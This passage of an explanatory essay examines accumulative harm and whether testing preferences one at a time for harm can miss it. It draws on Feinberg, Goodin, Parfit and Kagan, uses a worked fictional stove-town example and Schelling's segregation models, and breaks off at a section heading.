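# Preferences that are harmless singly and harmful together

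## Accumulative harm and the filtering of preferences

Accumulative harm comes from many acts, or from satisfying many people's preferences, when none of them would do harm alone. The stock example is car exhaust, which can make a city's air unhealthy even though one car on an empty road bothers nobody. The term comes from Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher who asked when the criminal law may restrict people's liberty. The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a thousand torturers, none of whom alone causes any victim noticeable pain.

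Accumulative harms are a problem for anyone who has to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Checking each preference separately and excluding those that would hurt somebody may not prevent these harms, because every preference can pass the check even when satisfying all of them together would be harmful.

### Adding up preferences, and leaving some out

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one decision or policy. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 households want wood fires and 200 residents have lung disease, and the council has to set a rule about fires. It could hold a vote, or it could estimate how much each household would enjoy its fire and how much each resident would suffer from the smoke, then choose the rule with the best total. Both procedures aggregate preferences, and in their simplest form both count every preference.

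Some theorists think it is a mistake to count every preference. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin worried about communities with enough bloody-minded members to push the total towards something vile, and he did not think the rarity of vicious preferences was an adequate reply. He distinguished two defences. An output filter rules out certain options, however high their total. Most legal rights work this way. A right to breathable air, for example, would stop the stove town's council from allowing unlimited fires, whatever the households felt about it. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count but leaves all the options open. The two can give different results even if the output filter operates from the start, because under an output filter the objectionable preferences still influence the choice among the remaining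 options.

The term "preference filter" here means an input filter, a rule that removes or discounts some preferences before anyone aggregates them. Goodin called the practice laundering. His main reason for it was respect. He argued that a state that counts a citizen's wish to see others humiliated has already insulted those others, even if a constitutional right later blocks the policy. He also held that people's own preferences can justify much laundering. When people lack information, their choices may not reflect what they want. They have cravings they wish they did not have, and passing demands that contradict their deeper aims. They may also agree to give up things that benefit them but harm others more, on condition that the others do the same.

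Goodin takes his last ground from the economist John Harsanyi. It concerns the purpose of aggregating preferences. A decision-maker counts other people's preferences out of human sympathy, and sympathy can hardly oblige anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if there were many sadists and each gained a great deal from it.

Sadism is an easy case because the content of the preference shows what is wrong with it. Harsanyi would find nothing objectionable in the content of a wish for a wood fire. The householder may be well informed, glad to have the wish, and well disposed towards the neighbours. Of Goodin's grounds for filtering preferences, only the bargain of mutual restraint comes close to covering the stove town, because it already depends on what many people want at once.

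### Why harm makes an attractive filter

Whoever runs a preference filter gains power over whose wishes count, so there is good reason to keep the filter narrow. A harm test is a filter that discounts a preference only if satisfying it would harm someone else. It adapts the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill made famous as a limit on what the state may forbid. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg (1978) thought one version of the principle was almost beyond controversy. On this version, the need to prevent harm to others always gives some reason for a prohibition. People who accept this can still disagree about whether that reason is always strong enough and whether other reasons count too. A harm test on preferences is less restrictive than a prohibition because, as Goodin observed of laundering preferences in general, it disregards a vote or a demand without forcing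 anyone to do anything.

Harm is an appealing dividing line partly because the alternatives have problems, two of which Feinberg examined in *Social Philosophy* (1973). Legal moralism would let the law suppress immoral conduct even where it has no victim. Feinberg pointed out that to enforce this against private conduct, the authorities would have to see into locked rooms, and the loss of privacy would far outweigh the benefit of outward conformity. The offence principle would let the law suppress what disgusts or shocks people. Feinberg accepted it with some reluctance, and only for conduct that would offend almost everybody, because people take genuine offence at useful or innocent things and widespread prejudice can make harmless conduct seem repellent. A harm test avoids most of these problems. In the stove town, it gives a say over other people's hearths to a neighbour whose lungs the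 smoke damages, but not to one who finds wood fires vulgar.

How narrow the test is depends on what counts as harm. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that every action affects somebody else, so no purely private sphere exists. Mill had already answered that the only interests that matter are those that ought to count as rights. Goodin found this circular if the aim is to explain where the rights come from. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, traces a similar worry to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that judgements about harm depend on prior judgements about rights and duties. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the general difficulty a scope problem, because a liberal needs a notion of harm narrow enough to protect freedom but wide enough to include the cases that plainly belong.

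Worsening someone's lung disease is a harm on any sensible account, so the stove town example does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. The example is difficult because there may be no single household whose fire made the residents ill.

### Three kinds of harm that look alike

A note in Feinberg's 1978 essay distinguishes accumulative harm from two related concepts. One is aggregative harm, which arises when an activity is often or even usually harmless but some instances of it do damage. His examples are drinking alcohol and possessing firearms. Allowing everybody to do these things increases the total harm, while banning them outright prevents many harmless and even beneficial instances along with the harmful ones. Licensing is a compromise, but he warned that it often has severe difficulties of its own.

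In the same note, competitive harm is the harm that losers of structured contests suffer when someone else's success defeats their interest in winning or getting ahead of others.

Accumulative harm arises when single instances of an activity are harmless up to a threshold, but the activity would be harmful if people generally did it. The threshold is the number of contributions above which harm begins or rises sharply. Feinberg noted that here too a blanket ban would prohibit harmless and useful acts.

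Drinking alcohol and commuting by car are both mostly innocent activities that do harm in total, but the harm arises differently. Perhaps one of a town's drinkers will get violent tonight, and someone who knew enough about him could identify his drink as the one that leads to injury. Nobody could identify the car that polluted the air, however much they knew, because the cars may be alike in every respect and the pollution came from all of them. A harm test applied with good information can therefore deal with aggregative harm, such as the harm from drinking. Applied to competitive harm, the test excludes too much, because every wish to win a race or a contract means that someone else loses, and anyone who uses it has to make an exception for fair contests. Applied to accumulative harm, such as air pollution, it may not identify any single preference as harmful.

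In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 1: Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) worked out how lawmakers should interpret the harm principle. As Kernohan (1995) words it in *Rights against Polluters*, Feinberg's definition of accumulative harm covers harm that many people's actions cause together when no one person's action is sufficient to cause it. This wording specifies no threshold, so it covers both harm that begins abruptly at the five-hundredth car and harm that increases gradually with no identifiable onset. Kernohan argued that the language of rights is adequate when a single factory poisons a river, but that on the leading theories of rights it cannot justify protecting people from pollution that is both public and accumulative. He wanted regulators to concentrate instead on preventing harm to people's interests.

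### The harmless torturers

Parfit's case removes everything that might let a critic attribute the harm to any particular person. It appears in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and has two stages.

In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts each day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on an instrument a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim could notice, but by the thousandth the victim is in severe pain. Nobody hesitates to say that the torturer caused this pain, because he made every turn.

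Then the torturers change their method. Each of the thousand now presses a button that turns the switch once on every one of the thousand instruments. Each victim's switch is still turned a thousand times, so the pain is just as severe, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it clear that they still act wrongly, and he considered two explanations, one based on the many tiny effects of each torturer's act and the other on what the torturers do together.

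The torturers case has a weakness as a guide to wood fires, because torturers mean to hurt people and a household that lights a stove wants to be warm. Some of the revulsion that readers feel at the case may be at the torturers' intention. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) argues that each torturer acts wrongly partly because each adds to the suffering knowingly and intentionally.

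Parfit also gave cases without malice. On a large lake, each fisherman who does not restrict his catch takes home more fish but lowers the total catch by much more than he gains, though the loss to any one of the others is trivial. After a few seasons there are not enough fish to feed the fishermen's children. A commuter who drives when he could take the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them would think the delay worth a complaint, but together the delays add up to more than half an hour, and if most commuters drive, everyone loses a long time every day. Car exhaust was another of his examples. In these cases the people who cause the harm are mostly the same people who suffer it, which makes a bargain among them easier to imagine. The stove town is an intermediate case between the lake and the torture chamber, because its households have innocent motives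 but the worst of the harm falls on a minority.

Parfit also offered a reason why people easily overlook these harms. For most of history people lived in small communities, where anyone who did serious damage gave a particular person an obvious complaint. If nobody had a complaint, people could reasonably infer that they had done no harm. That inference fails once a person can affect thousands or millions of others very slightly. A harm test that checks preferences one at a time for a victim relies on the same inference.

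### From acts to preferences

Feinberg and Parfit wrote about actions, but a preference has no effect until someone acts on it. The 1,000 households could long for a fire all winter without putting any smoke into the air. Testing a preference for harm therefore means asking what would happen if it were satisfied, and the answer depends on how it is satisfied. A household that wants a warm room may get one without smoke, but a household that specifically wants a wood fire cannot.

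The party that satisfies a preference need not be the person who has it. It may be a government that issues permits, a market that delivers firewood to anyone who pays, or an AI system that carries out requests for many people. This changes the problem. In *What We Together Do*, a later draft paper, Parfit (1988) observed that when I ask what I should do, your conduct is part of my circumstances, but when I ask what we should do, it is not. A torturer controls only his own button, so he has to take what the other 999 do as given. The council of the stove town is deciding how many fires there will be, so it doesn't have to take 999 of them as given when it considers the thousandth.

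A permit office can choose to consider each application separately and ask whether one more fire would hurt anybody. It is then in the same position as the torturer, except that it makes the decision a thousand times and has far more control over the result than any torturer had.

Blame also matters less here. Much of the argument about the torturers concerns whether each of them does wrong, and how badly, but nobody does wrong by wanting a fire. A council can discount that wish without accusing anyone, though a household that loses its fire may fairly ask why its harmless wish should count for less because other people share it.

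The question is whether a harm test should apply to preferences separately or together. A one-at-a-time test applies to each preference by itself. A joint test applies to a group of preferences, as if someone satisfied them all.

Philosophers have defended, or left room for, four kinds of answer. The first is to assess each preference singly but count all its effects, however small or unlikely. Parfit moved to a similar position about acts in the 1988 draft, where he withdrew his earlier claim that one must sometimes appeal to what people do together. The second is to judge the group of preferences as a whole, since the group does the harm. The third, Feinberg's own proposal, is to cap how many of the preferences may be satisfied together and then share out the permitted total. The fourth is to discount no preference that is harmless by itself, and to remedy any harm from the total by some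 means other than the filter.

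## How testing one preference at a time misses the harm

Testing preferences together rather than separately matters only if the harm from a group can differ from the sum of its members' separate harms. Let S be a set of preferences, and let H(S) be the harm that other people suffer when someone satisfies every preference in S and no others. H({i}) is then the harm from satisfying preference i alone. When harm is accumulative, H({i}) can be zero for every i in S even though H(S) is large, so someone who tests each preference alone and adds up the results can miss all of the harm.

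### The stove town in numbers

The stove town is a fictional example with figures that keep the arithmetic easy. Each of its 1,000 households gains 1 unit of well-being from a wood fire. Up to 500 fires can burn at once without harming the 200 residents who have lung disease. The example has two versions, which differ in what happens above 500 fires.

In the ramp version, each fire beyond the five-hundredth costs each resident 0.02 units, or 4 units across all 200. In the step version, the harm arrives all at once. As soon as more than 500 fires burn, each resident loses 10 units, or 2,000 in all, and further fires make no difference. If n fires are burning and n is greater than 500, then:

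- ramp version: H = 4 × (n − 500)
- step version: H = 2,000

With 500 fires or fewer, H is zero in both versions. With all 1,000 burning, both give 2,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of enjoyment, a total of −1,000. The highest possible total is +500, with 500 fires.

Suppose the council allows a fire unless it would harm somebody. It still has to decide what to assume about the other fires. If it judges each fire as if it were the only one, it allows all 1,000, because a single fire harms nobody, and the residents suffer the full harm.

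The council could instead judge each fire on the assumption that the other 999 are burning. In the ramp version, the extra fire does the residents 4 units of harm, so the council refuses it, and refuses every other fire for the same reason. In the step version, the other 999 fires have already done all the damage, so the extra fire adds nothing and the council allows all 1,000.

Or the council could take the applications in turn and ask what each fire would add to those it has already allowed. It would allow the first 500. The next fire would leave the residents 4 units worse off in the ramp version and 2,000 in the step version, so the council would refuse that application and every later one for the same reason.

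Finally, the council could run a joint test by working out H for whole groups of fires. The full 1,000 fail, so it looks for the largest group that passes, which has 500 fires. It needs this search because discounting all 1,000 wishes for failing as a set would leave a total of 0, the same result as the kind of blanket ban Feinberg warned about.

| How the council judges the fires | Ramp: fires allowed | Ramp: total | Step: fires allowed | Step: total |
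|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each as if it were the only one | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Each with the other 999 burning | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Each in turn, added to those already allowed | 500 | +500 | 500 | +500 |
| All together | 500 | +500 | 500 | +500 |

A harm test leaves out the household's enjoyment of its fire. Including it would not change any entry in the table, because any harmful fire in this town does at least 4 units of harm and brings only 1 unit of enjoyment.

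### Harm depends on the background

Three of these procedures test one fire at a time, and they disagree because they measure the fire against different backgrounds. If B is the set of fires that the council treats as already burning, the marginal effect of fire i is

H(B ∪ {i}) − H(B).

We can't say whether this fire does harm without specifying B, because the same fire, producing the same smoke, does 0, 4 or 2,000 units of harm depending on what else is burning.

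The choice of background makes no difference if the harm is purely additive. Parfit pointed out in his 1988 draft that when each act has the same effect however many other people act, its marginal effect equals the average effect. In the stove town, a fire's effect depends on how many others are burning. In the ramp version, 1,000 fires do an average of 2 units of harm each, but a fire on its own adds 0 units and a fire added to 999 others adds 4. If the council measured each fire's marginal effect with all the others burning and added up the results, it would get 4,000 units, twice the true harm. In the step version the same sum would be 0, although the residents lose 2,000 units.

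Judging the fires in turn avoids both errors. The council measures the effect of adding each fire to those already approved, so if it approved every fire, the effects would add up to exactly H of the whole set, whatever the order of applications. A council that measures these effects accurately and refuses every fire with a harmful marginal effect therefore cannot let harm build up unnoticed.

The other two backgrounds may also turn out to be false once the council has acted on them. A council that judges each fire as the only one ends up with 1,000. Suppose it instead reviews the permits every year, taking the previous winter's fires as the background. In the ramp version, starting from no fires, it allows all 1,000 in the first winter, none in the second, and keeps alternating. In the step version, it allows all 1,000 in the first winter and never sees a reason to change, because no single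 fire makes anything worse.

Judging households in turn gets the total right, but who gets a permit depends on the order in which they applied. The 501st household wants the same thing as the 500th, and its stove would give off the same smoke, but it goes without a fire because it applied later. The joint test can't determine which households should get permits either, because there are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ ways to pick 500 households out of 1,000, and all of them give a total of +500. Choosing among them requires another principle, such as fairness or need. If some households valued their fires more than others, judging in turn could also get the total wrong by giving permits to the households that cared least.

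### The structures a tester may meet

Harm can build up in several ways, including the ramp and the step, and a procedure that works for one may fail for another.

Testing one preference at a time can miss harm that builds up from many tiny effects. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) separates the physical impact of people's contributions, which grows with each one, from the harm, which depends on that impact and may grow less evenly. In the stove town, the impact is smoke. Above 500 fires in the ramp version, each resident loses 0.02 units with each extra fire, and a council might well disregard any loss below, say, 0.05. It would then allow the 501st fire, the 502nd and all the rest, even if it judged the applications in turn. Each resident would lose 10 units without the council ever recording a loss. The background is correct at every stage, and the test fails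 because the council rounds each effect down to zero. Whether an effect too small to notice is a harm at all is a separate dispute.

Thresholds cause a different problem. In the step version, a fire makes a difference only when exactly 500 others are already burning. A council that doesn't know where the threshold lies may not recognise the application that crosses it. One response is to test each fire by its expected harm, which is 2,000 units multiplied by the chance that this fire crosses the threshold.

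Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, allows for cases with several thresholds and cases in which some acts contribute more than others. A contribution can also help at one level and hurt at another. In her example, a seminar discussion suffers if the group is too small or too large, so one more student could help or hurt it, depending on who is already there.

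Once contributions have passed a threshold, the harm may be overdetermined, meaning that it would occur even if any one contributor had held back. In the simplest case, which comes from Parfit, two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. A tester who considers each shot alone will see that it is lethal and catch both gunmen, but one who takes the other shot as given will catch neither, because the victim would die anyway. The step version of the stove town is harder, because each fire looks harmless both when it is the only one and when all the others are burning.

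Parfit pictured such situations as terrain on which better outcomes are higher ground. With 1,000 fires burning, the ramp town is on a slope, since any household that puts its fire out gives up 1 unit and saves the residents 4. The step town is on a lower peak, where any one household's change leads down. The first household to put its fire out loses 1 unit and helps nobody. After 499 households have done so, the total has fallen from −1,000 to −1,499, but the 500th raises it to +500. Someone who watched the total change one household at a time would see it fall 499 times in a row, and each fall would be evidence that restraint does not work.

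In all these cases the contributions are of the same kind, so only their number matters, but some harms need different kinds of contribution. In an example from Kahn, people release three chemicals into a lake. Each chemical is harmless by itself, but any mixture of all three gives off a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first, thirty the second and forty the third. Removing any one release would make no difference, because other people have released the same chemical.

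Even judging the releases in turn can go wrong here. The authority would have to refuse everyone with whichever chemical appeared last in the queue. If that were the first chemical, it would turn away 20 people and satisfy 70. If it were the third, it would turn away 40 and satisfy only 50. So the order of applications affects both who gets what they want and how many do. An authority that looked at the whole set could see that 70 is the most it can safely allow.

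### When one move unsettles the next

Preferences can also combine when acting on one changes the circumstances in which other people try to satisfy theirs. The best-known model of this is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which scatters counters of two colours over a board and leaves some squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and its neighbours are the occupants of the eight squares around it. In the main version, a household is content if at least half its neighbours are of its own colour. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that would be true, without anticipating what others will do. The moves continue until every household is content or none can find a better place.

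A small made-up board shows how this works. It has six X households and six O households, and dots mark empty squares. Households take turns from left to right and top to bottom, over and over.

```
Start         After 8 moves     A mixed alternative

X . X O       X X . O           . O X X
X O . O       X X O O           O . O X
O X X O       X X . O           X O . O
. O . X       . . O O           X X O .
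```

At the start, 36 per cent of all neighbours are of the same group, and every household has at least one neighbour from the other group. The X in the third square of the top row moves first, one square to the left. If only that household had a preference about its neighbours, the moves would end there, and 45 per cent of neighbours would be alike. But other households have preferences too, and each move changes someone else's surroundings. The X in the bottom right corner is content at first and leaves only after its one X neighbour has gone. When the moves stop, 83 per cent of neighbours are alike, and seven of the twelve households have no neighbour from the other group.

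None of the households asked for that much separation. On the third board, the same twelve households are all content with 57 per cent of neighbours alike, and each has neighbours from both groups. If they would have enjoyed some mixture, seven of them lost something they valued through the eight moves. Someone testing one preference at a time would have found nothing objectionable in a wish not to be outnumbered. All twelve wishes can still be given full weight when assessed together, because whoever allocates the homes could choose the arrangement on the third board. The stove town's council can't do the same, because no arrangement of 1,000 fires would protect the residents.

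The model is a looser example than the lake, because one group's moves could produce some sorting even if the other group stayed put. But it shows that the harm can depend on where people end up and the order in which they move, as well as on how many preferences are satisfied.

One of the boards Schelling worked by hand had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 counters. At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours shared its colour, and 43 counters were discontent. By the end, the share of like neighbours was about four-fifths for one colour and five-sixths for the other, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from 13 to 54. When he moved the same counters in a different order, the sorting was even stronger.

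Popular accounts sometimes understate how strong a preference must be to produce segregation. *Emergence* (2025), a review of complex systems that uses one of several versions of the model, reports that a demand for 30 per cent like neighbours is enough. On Schelling's own boards, a demand for about a third produced only slight segregation, and the effect became striking at a half.

Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare argued in 2006 that the result depends on the sharp cut-off, which makes a household equally happy with any share above one half. They argued that segregation largely disappears if people respond to every small change in the mix. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy reran the model in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008) and found an error in Bruch and Mare's work, which they say Mare acknowledged.

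In the corrected model, gradual preferences also lead to segregation unless chance plays a large part in where people move. The probability that a household picks a given home is proportional to e^(βx), where x is the share of its own group nearby and β is the weight of that preference against chance. In a simplified version with two neighbourhoods, an even mix is the only stable outcome when β is 2 or less. At β = 3, about 93 per cent of each group ends up in its own neighbourhood. Van de Rijt and colleagues found segregation even among simulated households that preferred diversity, if they responded to small changes, rarely moved by mistake, and slightly preferred being surrounded by their own group to being surrounded by the other.

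Real people did not reproduce that last result. In *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015) had 399 Swedish pupils in 20 school classes move avatars around a six-by-six grid for points. When the scoring rewarded similar neighbours, the pupils separated into two distinct groups in 17 of the 20 games. When it rewarded both similarity and diversity, the simulations predicted heavy segregation, but most classes stayed well mixed. The simulated agents moved only to improve their score and settled for the best place they could find, while the pupils kept moving whenever their score was less than perfect, often to seemingly random squares. The games lasted at most two minutes and moving carried no penalty, so they are weak evidence about housing. But they suggest that the model is less reliable when people want both similarity and diversity, since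 its predictions were close in the games that rewarded only one.

None of this establishes that mild preferences divided actual cities, but survey evidence gives the idea some support. According to *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025), Americans' reported preferences did not match Schelling's assumptions but still produced segregation when used in the model. But preferences are only one possible cause. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and said his own subject might rank third behind them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. He also warned that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. A council that discounted residents' wishes as bigoted because their town was divided could therefore be trying to filter out preferences that nobody held.

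## The view that each preference can be tested by its own small effects

A council that tests fires one at a time can go wrong by measuring a fire against the wrong background or by rounding a small effect down to zero. Some philosophers conclude that if the council corrects these errors and counts every effect of each fire, however tiny or improbable, it will detect accumulative harm without also testing the fires together. These philosophers are mostly consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad the outcomes are, and they developed the view for acts rather than preferences.

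### Why Parfit stopped appealing to groups

In 1984 Parfit had three reasons for sometimes explaining a wrong by what people do together. First, in cases of overdetermination, such as the two gunmen, neither person's act makes the outcome worse. Second, pain may not be able to get worse without the sufferer noticing. Third, many people see nothing wrong in pressing a torturer's button once on a day when nobody else presses one. In the unfinished draft of 1988, Parfit wrote that the mistake had been his and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what groups do. He still believed that pain could become imperceptibly worse, though he did not argue for it there. He had new answers on the other two points.

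Parfit's answer on overdetermination distinguishes two senses of acting rightly. An objectively right act is what someone who knew all the relevant facts ought to do. A subjectively right act is what the person ought to do on the evidence available. Suppose floodwater is rising towards ten trapped miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close gate 3, even though they know that closing one of the other gates would save all ten. Parfit held that people should choose by the subjective standard, which for a consequentialist means choosing by expected harm and benefit.

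Parfit then returned to his map of outcomes, on which better outcomes are higher ground. One person can move only along a row or a column, while people who change together can also move diagonally. Someone on a slope can improve the outcome alone, so the effects of her own act are enough to show that it is wrong. In a flat valley, she changes nothing by acting differently alone. But holding back can't make the outcome worse, and it will help if enough others do the same, so Parfit thought she should hold back if there is the slightest chance that they will. On a lower peak, changing alone makes the outcome worse, and what she should do depends on what she can predict about the others.

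The legal scholar Donald Regan thought lower peaks exposed a flaw in consequentialism. In his case, two people who cannot communicate each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, neither could have done better alone, so each has acted rightly by consequentialist standards, even though they could have done better together. Parfit replied that the best outcome is an obvious one to coordinate on, so each should expect the other to choose B and should choose B too. Even someone who thought the other equally likely to choose A or B should choose B, because an even chance of the best outcome is better than an even chance of the second-best.

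Suppose every household in the step version of the stove town lights a fire. If households got nothing from their fires, one household holding back would make the outcome neither better nor worse. But a household that holds back loses a unit of enjoyment, so holding back alone makes the outcome slightly worse, even though the town would do better if half the households held back. Parfit said small costs often have this effect. The households would also find it harder to coordinate than the two people in Regan's case, who both do the same thing in the best outcome. The town does best when only half the households light fires, and households have no way to know which half they belong to.

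The view has more trouble with cases where people are certain what others will do. If neither gunman expected the other to shoot, each had reason to believe that he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly given his evidence. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. But if there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, neither shot had any bad expected effect, and Parfit turned to the gunmen's motives to explain why they might deserve blame. A council deciding whether to allow a household's fire cannot appeal to motives in this way, because there is nothing bad about wanting a warm evening. If the council is certain that the harm will happen anyway, the effects of that fire give the council no reason to refuse.

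### The torturer's nephew and the baked beans

Parfit's other new argument concerns a torturer's innocent nephew. On the torturers' day off, his uncle offers him a turn at the machine. If the nephew presses the button, he will increase the painful stimulus to each victim by the same imperceptible amount as a torturer does on a working day. Anyone who thinks this is harmless must say the same about the effects of each torturer's act, and can then explain why the torturers act wrongly only by appealing to the group.

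Parfit thought the nephew would be acting wrongly. The machines might already be half-primed because half the torturers have pressed their buttons, or because lightning has caused a short circuit. The nephew would be acting with other people in the first case and alone in the second, but his press would do the same thing to the victims in both. Parfit concluded that the moral objection to it must also be the same.

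In the stove town, a forest fire could play the same role as the lightning. Suppose it has already filled the air with as much smoke as 500 stoves. The first household to light its stove then harms the residents by 4 units in the ramp version and 2,000 in the step version, although no other household has a fire. A council will notice this if it measures the effect of each fire given the actual state of the air, but could miss it if it considers only the combined effect of the households' fires and leaves out the forest fire.

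The comparison shows that the source of the existing pain is irrelevant, but not that one more press makes the pain worse. It will therefore not persuade someone who doubts that an imperceptible increase in pain is an increase at all.

Parfit borrowed his last device from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In Glover's story, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats the lunch of one of its 100 villagers. They return the next week with some moral qualms, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans and that the pleasure of a single bean is too slight to notice. Each bandit then takes one bean from every plate, and they leave pleased, believing they have done no harm. Each bandit has still eaten 100 beans, and the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover drew a principle of divisibility from this story. *Making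 No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that under this principle a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm it helps to produce, not as zero.

Parfit called two cases a Glover pair if people do the same total harm or good in both, but each person affects one other person a great deal in the first case and many people very slightly in the second. The torturers of the Bad Old Days and the later torturers who press buttons form such a pair. Parfit held that acts in the two cases are equally wrong if the harm is also distributed in the same way. Blame can differ, because doing concentrated harm may take more brutality. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet may show a worse character than an airman who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, though the soldier's act is no worse.

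Parfit recommended the pairs as a way to correct for weak sympathy. Someone whose act has tiny effects on many people should imagine it having the same total effect on one. In the ramp version of the town, a fire beyond the five-hundredth is paired with one that harms a single resident by 4 units and no one else. Few councils would impose that on a neighbour to give a household 1 unit of enjoyment.

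Not everybody agrees that giving a pint of water to one thirsty traveller is equivalent to giving a drop each to 10,000. Giving the pint can seem to matter more. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* raises a difficulty for this view, adapted from Parfit. In the example, 10,001 equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step, with Zoe at the bottom. Each step has a canteen. The lowest canteen is empty, and each higher one holds one drop more than the one below, up to a full pint at the top. If Zoe moved to the top and everyone else moved down one step, she would gain a pint and the others would lose a drop each. If concentrated help matters more, the move is an improvement. Yet it changes only who stands on which step, with one traveller still on each.

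The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve replies that a weak claim counts against a strong one only if a person would be entitled to satisfy the weak claim for herself instead of helping someone with the strong one. On this view, nobody may secure a drop for herself if doing so would deprive someone else of a pint, so Zoe's claim is the only one that counts. Barnett finds this reply interesting but not conclusive. The reasoning could be dangerous if applied to the stove town one permit at a time. A resident who stands to lose 0.02 units has a claim one-fiftieth the size of the household's, and dismissing it as too weak to count would have the same result as rounding it down to zero.

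### Kagan's triggering argument

Glover pairs help with effects that are certain but small. When an act will probably have no effect at all, defenders of single effects turn to probability. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the argument its best-known form, which goes in four steps:

1. If enough people perform some act, the result is bad, and if nobody does, it isn't.
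2. So there must be some number of acts at which one more makes the result worse. An act that takes the number to that point is a trigger.
3. People do not usually know how many others will act, so each has some chance of being the one whose act makes the difference.
4. That chance is small, but the harm is large, so each act has an expected harm worth taking seriously.

Suppose n people act, their acts trigger a harm of size B, and each person has a 1/n chance of making the difference. The expected harm of one act is then B/n. If the acts also bring a total benefit of g, divided equally among them, each brings g/n. If the acts together do more harm than good, B is greater than g, so B/n is greater than g/n, and each act's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. If there are several triggers, each causes only part of the harm, but an act is more likely to hit one.

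Kagan gives the example of buying a chicken, assuming that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it. The butcher does not respond to single sales. He orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25 chickens, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that turns yellow when the next sale will complete a batch. A shopper who saw yellow would know that her purchase would make 25 chickens suffer. Real counters have no such light, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 chickens suffer, and her expected effect is the suffering of one chicken. She does not need to know the size of the batch, because her expected effect is the same for any size. If the batch is 100, she has a 1 in 100 chance of making 100 chickens suffer.

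Kagan then corrects a simplification. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. That includes the fiftieth buyer, whose purchase made the light flash red, because the next customer would have set it off instead. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have saved a crate of chickens by staying away. Whether a purchase makes a difference therefore depends on the total number of buyers, and a shopper who doesn't know that number still has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group where she makes a difference. Similarly, in the step version of the stove town, the 501st household to light its fire makes no difference if 499 more follow. If nobody follows, any of the 501 households could spare the residents 2,000 units by putting its fire out.

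The argument works only if there is some point at which one more act makes things worse. Kagan thinks there is such a point even for gradual harms such as the torturers'. Critics argue that vague harms need not have one, and others argue that slack in supply chains can absorb a single shopper's purchase. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden found a clear exception, but it requires infinitely many people. If everyone goes to hell only when infinitely many people flip a switch, one more flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making the difference.

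For the finite case, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) answers the objection that climate harm emerges only from large quantities of gas, so one person's emissions cannot contribute to it. Water needs at least 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so one molecule cannot freeze by itself, but adding one to 274 makes the difference. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls it the first-increment fallacy to conclude that every contribution is harmless because the first one is. The stove town's council makes this mistake when it judges each fire as though it were the only one.

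### The expected harm of one fire

Suppose a household has no idea how many of the other 999 will light a fire, and thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. In the step version, its fire does harm only if exactly 500 others are burning. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000 and the harm would be 2,000 units, so the expected harm is 2 units. In the ramp version, its fire does 4 units of harm if 500 or more others are burning. That is true for half the possible numbers, so the expected harm is also 2 units.

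The answers match for a general reason. Write H(n) for the harm when n fires burn. The expected harm of one fire is the average of all the possible steps up:

[(H(1) − H(0)) + (H(2) − H(1)) + … + (H(1,000) − H(999))] / 1,000

Every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves [H(1,000) − H(0)] / 1,000 = 2,000 / 1,000 = 2, which is the average harm per fire when all 1,000 burn. This average does not depend on how the harm builds up between 0 and 1,000 fires.

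Hedden uses the same cancellation to avoid the dispute about imperceptible effects. If the household lights its fire, the town will have between 1 and 1,000 fires, each number equally likely. If it doesn't, the town will have between 0 and 999. Each number from 1 to 999 has the same probability either way, so lighting the fire only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no fires with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 fires. That makes the expected outcome worse as long as 1,000 fires are worse than none, whether or not the 501st fire hurts anyone.

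The fire brings 1 unit of enjoyment and 2 units of expected harm, so the test counts against it. The test has to weigh harm against enjoyment, because one that rejected any expected harm would exclude almost everything people want.

### When every household gets the same answer

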